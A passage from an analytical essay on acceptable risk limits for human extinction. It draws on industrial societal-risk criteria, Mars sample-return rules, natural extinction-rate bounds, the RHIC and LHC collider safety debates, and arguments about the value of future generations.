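| US reactor goal, accidental death | 1 in 2 million | 0.5% |
| One in a million over 70 years | 1 in 70 million | 0.014% |

None of these limits depends on how many people would die together. Suppose each of eight billion people faces a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year. About 800,000 will die annually, but humanity will survive. If the same risk comes from one shared danger that would kill everyone, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all eight billion die, and otherwise no one does. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or rule out both.

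### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators deal with this problem by setting separate limits on societal risk, which HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes as the risk of large numbers of people dying "in one go". They usually plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*, which gives an FN curve. The limit is a line on the same graph that slopes downward, because regulators want larger accidents to be rarer.

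HSE has published only one point on such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the danger that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE applies the limit to one major industrial activity at a time, such as a chemical works or a pipeline.

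To extend this point to larger accidents, someone has to decide how quickly tolerance should fall as deaths rise. The general formula is

F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)ᵃ

where F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of an accident killing *N* or more people. If *a* is 1, tolerance falls in proportion to deaths, so an accident twice as large must be half as frequent. If *a* is 2, it falls with the square of deaths, and an accident twice as large must be a quarter as frequent.

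Eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many as 50. The proportional rule therefore divides 1 in 5,000 by 160 million, which gives 1 in 800 billion, or about 10⁻¹² a year. The squared rule divides by 160 million twice and gives about 10⁻²⁰.

| Deaths | Proportional rule, per year | Squared rule, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
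| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

Multiplying an event's frequency by the number of people it kills gives the expected deaths per year. The proportional rule allows 0.01, or one expected death per century, however many people the event kills. For an event that kills eight billion people, the squared rule allows one expected death every 16 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

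### Whether to use the steeper rule

Supporters of a steeper rule can point out that one accident killing 100 people usually causes more alarm and political upheaval than 100 separate road deaths. A large disaster can also destroy the hospitals, businesses and families that survivors would rely on, so the harm may grow faster than the death toll. Kent argues that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad for society as one. On that view, the proportional rule is the most lenient defensible rule, and a steeper one may be right.

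Some officials have used the steeper rule, under which the acceptable frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. For many years, Dutch guidance for hazardous sites called for accidents killing ten or more people to happen less than once in 100,000 years, and those killing 100 or more less than once in ten million years.

A squared rule can lead to more deaths. It gives an accident that kills 100 people 10,000 times the weight of a single death. A 1% yearly chance of such an accident would then have the same weight as 100 separate deaths a year, although the expected number of deaths is only one. A regulator following the rule would accept 99 separate deaths every year to remove that chance.

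HSE moved away from such weighting for chemical sites. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors that recent research had questioned formulas that explicitly give extra weight to large accidents. HSE preferred to measure risk by expected deaths, and it used the proportional rule to extend the 50-death point to accidents of other sizes. The guidance also said that HSE did not force companies to reduce a risk on societal grounds alone, so even the original point was less strict in practice than the word "intolerable" suggests.

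The squared rule also gives too little weight to extinction itself. It makes a war that kills everyone only about 2% worse than one that kills 99% of people, although Parfit thought the difference between those two wars mattered most. Anyone who agrees with Parfit needs to count the loss of the future directly, because no smooth curve based on the number of deaths will capture it.

So the proportional rule seems the better default for counting deaths, and the case for a stricter limit on extinction has to rest on something other than the number of deaths. But even the proportional figure is shaky, because it extrapolates from one political decision about one industrial area by a factor of 160 million. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Small changes in the rule also have huge effects when extrapolated this far. Raising the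 exponent *a* from 1 to 1.1 makes the extinction limit nearly seven times stricter, and no record of accidents could show which value is right for eight billion deaths. Starting from the Dutch line instead of the British point makes the squared limit 500 times stricter.

A limit of 10⁻²⁰ would also be impossible to check, since the chance of a mistake in the safety assessment would be vastly greater than the risk being assessed. Other starting points give different limits. Kent, for instance, scaled down from limits on radiation exposure, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested a limit of one in 100 million for extinction, which is far looser than either extrapolation.

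HSE left open whether any such number exists. It noted that regulators have no agreed way to weigh the fear of harming future generations irreversibly. It also believed that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", to risk at all. This is better read as a warning that the method was never designed for extinction than as a literal rule. A literal rule would prohibit almost everything, because few activities have exactly zero chance of contributing to a global disaster.

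### The limit for Martian samples

Space agencies have had to choose a risk limit for bringing back soil from Mars, a hazard that might be global. The soil could contain living organisms, and nobody can completely rule out that they would spread on Earth and do harm. In 2012, a European Science Foundation panel advising the European Space Agency recommended keeping the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle below one in a million.

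The panel's limit covered any particle at least 10 nanometres across, a size smaller than most viruses. Earlier planning had used 200 nanometres, but biologists had since learned more about very small microbes and about virus-like particles that carry genes between bacteria, so the panel lowered the size and kept the same probability. The limit is a design requirement for missions, not a general law, and it has not yet been used because no mission has brought anything back from Mars.

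The Martian limit of one in a million is much higher than 10⁻¹², but it covers the release of a particle, not extinction. Most particles would probably be harmless. A release would cause extinction only if the particle contained life that could survive on Earth, spread, and kill people everywhere. If the chance of all that were one in a million, the mission's extinction risk would be 10⁻¹², close to what the proportional rule allows in a year. That agreement is a coincidence, since the second one in a million is only an illustration. The advantage of limiting releases is that engineers can test seals and containers, whereas nobody can test how dangerous an unknown organism would be.

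Martian rock also reaches Earth naturally, as meteorites, but most meteorites spend a very long time in space before they land. A fresh sample would not, which weakens the argument some people have made that the meteorites are evidence a sample would be safe. Comparisons with nature have similar problems when they are used for other extinction risks.

### Nature as a benchmark

Humanity has always lived with some risk from asteroids and volcanoes, so it might seem reasonable to accept a new risk that is no larger. Applying this standard requires knowing how large the natural risk is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived their upper bounds of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year from humanity's age rather than from a list of natural dangers, because any list might miss one.

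Survivorship bias might make these bounds too low, because only survivors can look back. To measure this effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the arrival of "observers", people capable of studying their own history. In the simplest model, observers appear by chance at a constant rate. If extinction usually comes quickly, the few populations that produce observers before dying out do so unusually early, so those observers look back on a short past. In this model, the bound of 1 in 87,000 rises to at most about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000, however slowly observers appear.

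The bounds fail if observers can never appear until a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years has passed, because every observer would then have a long past whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development does not seem to have followed a fixed timetable.

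Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. The typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A high estimate for mammals gives a yearly extinction rate of about 1 in 560,000. These figures all imply a yearly risk well below the bound of 1 in 87,000, but some imply a risk slightly above 1 in 870,000, so the lowest bound deserves more caution.

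Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, also objects that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence of how modern societies would cope with a natural disaster. Asteroids may be no more frequent than they were 100,000 years ago, but modern societies depend on trade, power grids and other systems that a disaster could disrupt. This objection seems strong for the collapse of civilization, which has existed for only about 10,000 years. It is weaker for extinction, because a disaster would have to kill people everywhere, including those who depend least on those systems.

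Modern conditions could still turn a natural event into a greater danger. A country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had multiplied the risk by at least 14 to 870, depending on which bound is used. Most of the danger would then come from human activity, so it would be odd to count it as part of the natural benchmark.

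#### From "no worse than nature" to "acceptable"

The best argument for the benchmark is consistency. If people spend little to reduce a natural extinction risk, it seems strange for them to give up a valuable technology to avoid an artificial risk of the same size.

But people never chose the natural risk, and they may have had no way to reduce it, just as their ancestors could not deflect an asteroid. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that reducing natural risks may be worth the cost even though they are low, depending on how much people value future generations. If so, living with the natural risk is a poor reason to add a similar one. Unlike a natural hazard, a new technology is built by people who could decide not to build it, so they owe everyone else a justification for the risk.

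The benchmark is also hard to use because the known figures are upper bounds. A new risk above 1 in 14,000 a year almost certainly exceeds the natural risk, but a smaller one may exceed it too, since the true natural rate could be far lower. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If only events on that scale threaten humanity, and every one would kill everyone, the natural risk is about 1 in 30 million a year. In that case, a developer who added a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, on the grounds that it matched the natural rate, would be adding about 35 times the natural risk.

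Even at that lower rate, the natural risk exceeds the limits scaled up from Canvey Island. If only one mass extinction in 10,000 were severe enough to kill all humans, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 300 billion, still more than the proportional rule allows. The two methods can therefore give very different answers for the same activity, though this doesn't refute the rule, which concerns activities that people can refuse.

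Even an accurate estimate of the natural extinction risk would not be a safe limit for each new activity, because the risks add up. If the natural risk were 1 in 870,000 a year and there were no others, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 600,000 years. Ten new technologies that each added the same risk would raise the total to about 1 in 79,000 a year and cut that period to about 55,000 years, even though each technology met the limit.

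Safety regulators avoid this by allowing only a fraction of the background risk. HSE's limit for the public is a hundredth of the average yearly risk of death, and its broadly acceptable level is a ten-thousandth. The US reactor goals allow a thousandth of the existing risk of accidental death. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, a thousandth of it would be 1 in 870 million, and a thousand new activities at that level would together add about as much risk as nature does.

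## The debate over experiments that might destroy the Earth

Physicists building the atomic bomb seem to have been the first to ask seriously what chance of destroying the world was worth taking. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, published an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely.

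Compton's limit became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him. According to her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was "slightly less", so the project continued.

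About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War killed on an average day. The limit might therefore look reasonable to someone who counted only people then alive and thought the bomb would shorten the war. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, rules out even a three-in-a-million risk.

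No known calculation supports the figure. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists argued that heated air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, but Kent found nothing in the report resembling a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had already written in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did name the figure, since he apparently never corrected Buck. If so, the figure is a rare record of the risk a senior scientist thought worth taking in wartime, though it is no guide to the actual danger.

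### The Brookhaven safety papers

The question came up again in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared the collisions might create a black hole, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

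The hardest fear to dismiss concerned strange matter, a hypothetical substance that contains a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. If a small lump of it, called a strangelet, were stable and negatively charged, it might attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. It could eventually turn the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review these fears. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a strangelet disaster required several unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to be negatively charged and last long enough to do harm, and a collision would have to produce one. The last condition was especially doubtful because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely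 hot. In one model, the chance of RHIC ever making a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

The committee also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, while RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived, so such collisions can't commonly produce dangerous strangelets.

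*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) pointed out a gap in this comparison. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop and grow. RHIC's beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

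Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms stars, and would eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers would notice if this raised the number of supernovae by half. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years.

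The table shows the bounds from both papers, using the committee's revised figures for the Moon. The last column multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
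| Moon: gold hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The committee took the first row most seriously, because theory suggested that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was a good substitute for gold. But when it considered only gold striking iron at RHIC's full energy, the Moon's survival gave an upper bound of 1, so it ruled nothing out.

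The evidence from stars was also inconclusive, because a strangelet might last long enough to stop in the collider's shielding and start growing there, yet decay harmlessly in space long before a star could form. The committee therefore conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such gaps in the empirical evidence but noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

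### What the physicists said about their bounds

Both papers made the bounds sound more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is one divided by their yearly bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the true risk equalled that bound, RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in that time, and the formula for accumulated risk, 1 − e^(−pt), gives a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed. They made the same mistake when they said that RHIC could safely run for five million years if strangelets destroyed stars very slowly. The true risk could be lower than these upper bounds, so running RHIC for that long might still be safe, but the evidence from stars could not establish that it was.

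The first version of the committee's report contained bounds ten times higher than those in the table. According to Kent, that version described even a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With a world population of six billion, a risk at that bound would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent later guessed how this might have happened. On the committee's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero, so its survival rules that out. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would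 have to be about three times higher.

After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and knew of no attempt to have it reauthorised. Johnson explains that American law leaves government agencies to decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable, and that courts rarely review those decisions. By 2016, the laboratory had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

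### Kent's limits, from 120 deaths to 10⁻²²

Kent considered whether the bounds would be reassuring without the theoretical arguments. He started from the figure of 120 expected deaths and asked whether the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought it clearly would not have, and guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths.

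Kent compared a small chance of a huge loss with a smaller, certain loss by assuming that a gamble is at least as bad as the certain loss of its expected number of deaths, and that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is then at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and worse for anyone especially averse to losing many people at once. The gamble is therefore unacceptable if 120 certain deaths would be.

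One certain death is not negligible, so for a risk to be negligible, the expected number of deaths must be well below one. With a world population of six billion, the probability of destroying the Earth must therefore be far below one in six billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limit applies to the whole experiment, not to each year. Only the first bound in the table is below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and in expected deaths it still allows the equivalent of a one in eight chance of killing one person.

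To find an acceptable yearly risk, Kent started from the rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for burying solid nuclear waste. The rules set a firm limit of 10⁻⁵ a year on the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed, and required operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 10⁻⁶. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. A 10⁻⁶ chance of killing five people gives the same expected number of deaths as a chance of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ of killing six billion, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵. An acceptable yearly risk of extinction would have to be much lower than that.

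This step is shakier than the first two. Kent used the level at which operators could stop reducing the risk, and starting from the firm limit would have given 10⁻¹⁴. The rules also protect the people most at risk from one facility, and Kent doesn't describe them as requiring a facility to be twice as safe if an accident would kill twice as many people. The Canvey Island limit, which does concern total deaths, allows 2,000 times as many expected deaths a year, but it marks where a risk becomes intolerable, while Kent started near the level where regulators stop asking for improvements.

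The strictest figure counts future lives. Kent supposed that about 10¹⁰ people would be alive at any time for the next billion years, and that each would live for 100 years. That makes

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

or ten million times as many as are alive today. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year. Kent counted each future life as fully as a present one, partly because the radiation rules also required at least equal protection for people in the future. He called the calculation crude, but noted that it left out any people who might live on other planets.

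It also assumes that humanity would otherwise have a reasonable chance of lasting a billion years. If humanity already faced a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, its life expectancy would be only 10,000 years. The expected number of future lives would then be about 10¹², or 100 times today's population, and the same method would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁷. Counting future lives therefore makes the limit 10 million times stricter if the rest of the future is safe enough for humanity to last a billion years, but only 100 times stricter at this higher level of risk.

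### Objections to Kent's limits

Alvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote one of the safety papers and led the panel from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, according to *New Scientist*. His objection is reasonable in that 120 deaths is an upper limit based on the evidence, not a forecast. If the physicists' theories are right, the true figure is zero. But Kent was asking whether the bound alone was reassuring, and multiplying is an appropriate way to judge that. Without it, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk to everyone looks no worse than the same risk to one person, which is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack.

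Others objected that Kent ignored the benefits of research. Kent replied that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for them, because no discovery at RHIC would have justified that many deaths. This is convincing for the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, but much less so for the stricter limits, as Kent partly conceded. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that later saved many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. The benefit is uncertain, since RHIC might also contribute to something harmful, but the two chances need not be equal.

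A yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ is also very small if only people now alive count, since it equals six millionths of an expected death. According to the accident figures in the seat-belt study from the 1970s, about twenty car trips carry the same risk, so the laboratory's staff would cause more expected deaths by driving to work. Anyone who wants a limit that strict must therefore rely on the value of future lives, or on the unfairness of imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

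A third objection was that such limits would halt progress. Kent thought this premature. Regulators already used limits of one in a million, and physicists could have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC by doing more theoretical work and testing the new physics cautiously before running the full experiment. Some experiments might be delayed or never happen, which Kent considered acceptable. A strict policy would need to change if nobody could apply it consistently, but critics would first have to show which activities it made impossible.

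Some people also told Kent that survival isn't the only thing of value, and that since most individuals take risks for pleasure, perhaps humanity should too. Kent agreed that this was arguable, but replied that concern for human life is more widely shared than any alternative that could guide public policy.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a version of the natural benchmark, the "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the one from asteroids. Kent put the yearly chance of a 10-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth at about 10⁻⁸, and the resulting extinction risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year from the evidence of stars falls inside that range, so it would pass the test at the upper end and fail at the lower end. Kent was not persuaded by the test, arguing that if an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, few would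 excuse it on the grounds that many more die of natural causes.

### Tegmark and Bostrom's bound

The Brookhaven papers also overlooked survivorship bias. Tegmark and Bostrom noted in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if a change in the vacuum typically wiped out regions like ours every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers might conclude that they were safe.

The survival of other planets is evidence that avoids this problem, because if Mars had turned into strange matter, people on Earth could probably have survived to notice. This reasoning doesn't apply to a vacuum catastrophe, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

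Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most planets that formed late would lie in regions that had already been destroyed, so a typical observer would live on a planet that formed much earlier than the Earth did. They compared the Earth's date with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. With 95% confidence, the limit is once in 2.5 billion years.

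They applied this to colliders using the Brookhaven committee's finding that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a risk of at most 10⁻¹² a year.

Over ten years, this bound allows about 0.06 expected deaths among six billion people, which meets Kent's condition for negligible risk. But the bound is still 1,000 times higher than the limit Kent took from radiation policy and ten billion times higher than the limit that counts future lives. It depends on a model of planet formation and on the factor of 1,000 used to compare natural and artificial collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom thought errors in the model would change the result only slightly. An error in the factor could matter much more, and the same kind of comparison had caused problems for the argument about the Moon.

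### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a general argument. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. But a decision-maker needs the probability of disaster overall, including the case in which the reasoning is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

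Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes a risk of about one in a billion, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

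If the report had calculated a risk of 10⁻²² instead, the total would still be one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. But that possibility would hardly change a calculated risk of 1 in 100.

Error rates in research and medicine suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers faced as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Errors can also come from a faulty model rather than faulty arithmetic. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one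 form of lithium.

The argument from stars used by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument were flawed would then have to be less than about 1 in 19 million to keep the overall risk below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The argument did not in fact account for the bias towards surviving observers, and Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this only after RHIC had been running for five years.

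But the correction also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, because the new bound was lower than the old one. Even if every calculation about stars were wrong, a disaster would still require strangelets that are stable, have a negative charge and form in a collision. So the probability of disaster given a flaw could be tiny. A bare calculation cannot supply this probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest number to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, but a much lower figure seems defensible for a danger with no positive evidence behind it.

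When an argument gives a risk of 10⁻²², extra uncertainty can raise the estimate far more than it can lower it, though for middling probabilities it could do either as easily. Another worry is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. Their own reasoning could also contain a mistake, but even someone 90% sure that they were wrong would still raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

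#### What this means for very strict limits

A second independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study of black holes at the LHC used this approach. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago. If they could lose it, cosmic rays should have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see, unless the holes grew too slowly to threaten the Earth.

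Kent's limits are hard to meet even with this approach. Suppose again that each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if all of them are. It would take four independent arguments to reach 10⁻¹⁵ and seven to get below 10⁻²². Real arguments about a collider often rely on the same physics, so they may fail together. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that at a conference Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The physics, if correct, may well justify that figure, but nobody should be that confident that it is correct.

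This means that nobody can show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻²² just by producing an estimate below it. The limit could still be right, because how much risk is acceptable depends on what would be lost and gained, not on how well people can measure the risk. But for an activity that could plausibly cause extinction, a limit that strict would usually amount to a ban. Good arguments might show that an experiment meets a looser limit, such as a total risk of one in a million, though that limit permits thousands of expected deaths.

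Anyone who finds both options unacceptable can still try to reduce the chance of error. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. Kent wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to bring in experts with no stake in whether the experiment went ahead.

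## How the value of future generations lowers the acceptable risk

Kent's limit of 10⁻²² a year was so strict because it counted the people who would never be born. The same reasoning can cover any activity, and it can also take in what society gains. Suppose an activity brings a benefit *B* and adds a probability *p* of extinction, and extinction would destroy something worth *V*. The risk is then worth taking only if

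B > p × V

which makes the highest acceptable probability *B*/*V*.

Suppose a technology would save a million lives, and every life saved or lost counts equally. The more lives would be lost to extinction, the lower the acceptable risk of the technology causing it.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10¹² | 1 in 1 million |
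| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100 billion |

The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from a scenario in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Kent's total was ten times higher because he assumed ten billion people at a time.

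These totals are the numbers of future lives that are possible, but the rule uses the expected number. If humanity had only a 1% chance of realising Bostrom's scenario and would otherwise die out soon, the expected number of future lives would be 10¹⁴, and the limit would rise to 1 in 100 million. Critics say the calculation overlooks later dangers, an objection discussed below under time horizons.

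Even so, the future can easily outweigh everything else in the sum. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantifies Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars. A population of ten billion living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁹ years of life in total. A war that killed everyone would eliminate about a million times as many of those years as a war that killed 99% of people and was followed by a thousand-year recovery, which would eliminate about 8 × 10¹².

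The very low limits apply only to benefits that stay in the present, such as a few decades of cheaper energy. If a technology made every future life 1% better, the total benefit would grow with the number of future lives, and a one-off risk of almost 1% would pass the test however many there were. A technology that reduced other extinction risks by more than it added would also pass. So a long future doesn't automatically rule out risky technologies, but their supporters would have to show that the benefits last.

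### Very cautious or extremely cautious

Ng counted welfare instead of lives. Humanity's expected welfare is the sum, over all future years, of each year's total welfare multiplied by the chance that humanity is still alive then. If the extinction rate is a constant *r* and total welfare grows at a constant rate *i*, the sum is *W*/(*r* − *i*), where *W* is this year's welfare.

If the extinction risk is 0.01% a year, as Ng suggested, and welfare doesn't grow, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare. A gain worth one year of that welfare would then justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 1 in 10,000. If welfare grew by 0.009% a year, the future would be worth ten times as much, and the acceptable risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. If welfare grew at least as fast as the extinction rate, the future's value would be infinite, and no finite gain could justify any added risk. Ng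 thought people should be extremely cautious in that case, but only very cautious if the value is finite, which still allows them to weigh gains against risks.

In 1991, world population was growing by more than 1% a year and incomes were rising too, far faster than any believable extinction rate. This made the infinite case look plausible, but Ng argued that such growth can't continue. After 20,000 years of 1% growth, there would be about 10⁸⁶ times as many people, and their bodies alone would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light years, the furthest anyone could have travelled. Doubling the time would give people access to about eight times as much matter but would square the growth factor, so even very slow exponential growth must eventually stop.

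Happiness per person is also limited by what a brain can feel. Ng allowed that genetic engineering might raise that limit by a factor of a million or even a trillion. But beyond some point more happiness would require a bigger brain, and the same shortage of matter limits how big brains can get.

This is a convincing case against endless exponential growth, but it doesn't quite show that expected welfare is finite. It is infinite if there is any chance, even one in a trillion, of an endless future with good lives in it, and Ng conceded that nobody knows for certain whether the universe is a closed system that must run down. But someone who accepted the infinite sum would have to forbid nearly everything, since almost any policy might slightly change humanity's odds of survival. That seems a better reason to distrust infinite sums than to forbid nearly everything.

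#### A generation that cares only partly about its successors

Most people care about future generations, but less than they care about themselves. Ng showed that this attitude leads to a paradox if the future is infinitely valuable. Suppose the present generation values its successors' welfare at a thousandth of its own, so it would give up one unit of welfare only if they gained at least 1,000. A thousandth of infinity is still infinity, so when extinction is at stake, this generation has to behave as if it were perfectly unselfish.

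The present generation could trade its own welfare directly against the probability of extinction, for instance by accepting a 0.1% risk in return for some large gain. Ng argued that this would be inconsistent, because it would sacrifice an infinite amount of expected future welfare for a finite gain while refusing to give up one unit of present welfare to provide 999 units for later generations. Both the present generation and its successors could do better if it ran less risk and was less generous to them in ordinary trade-offs.

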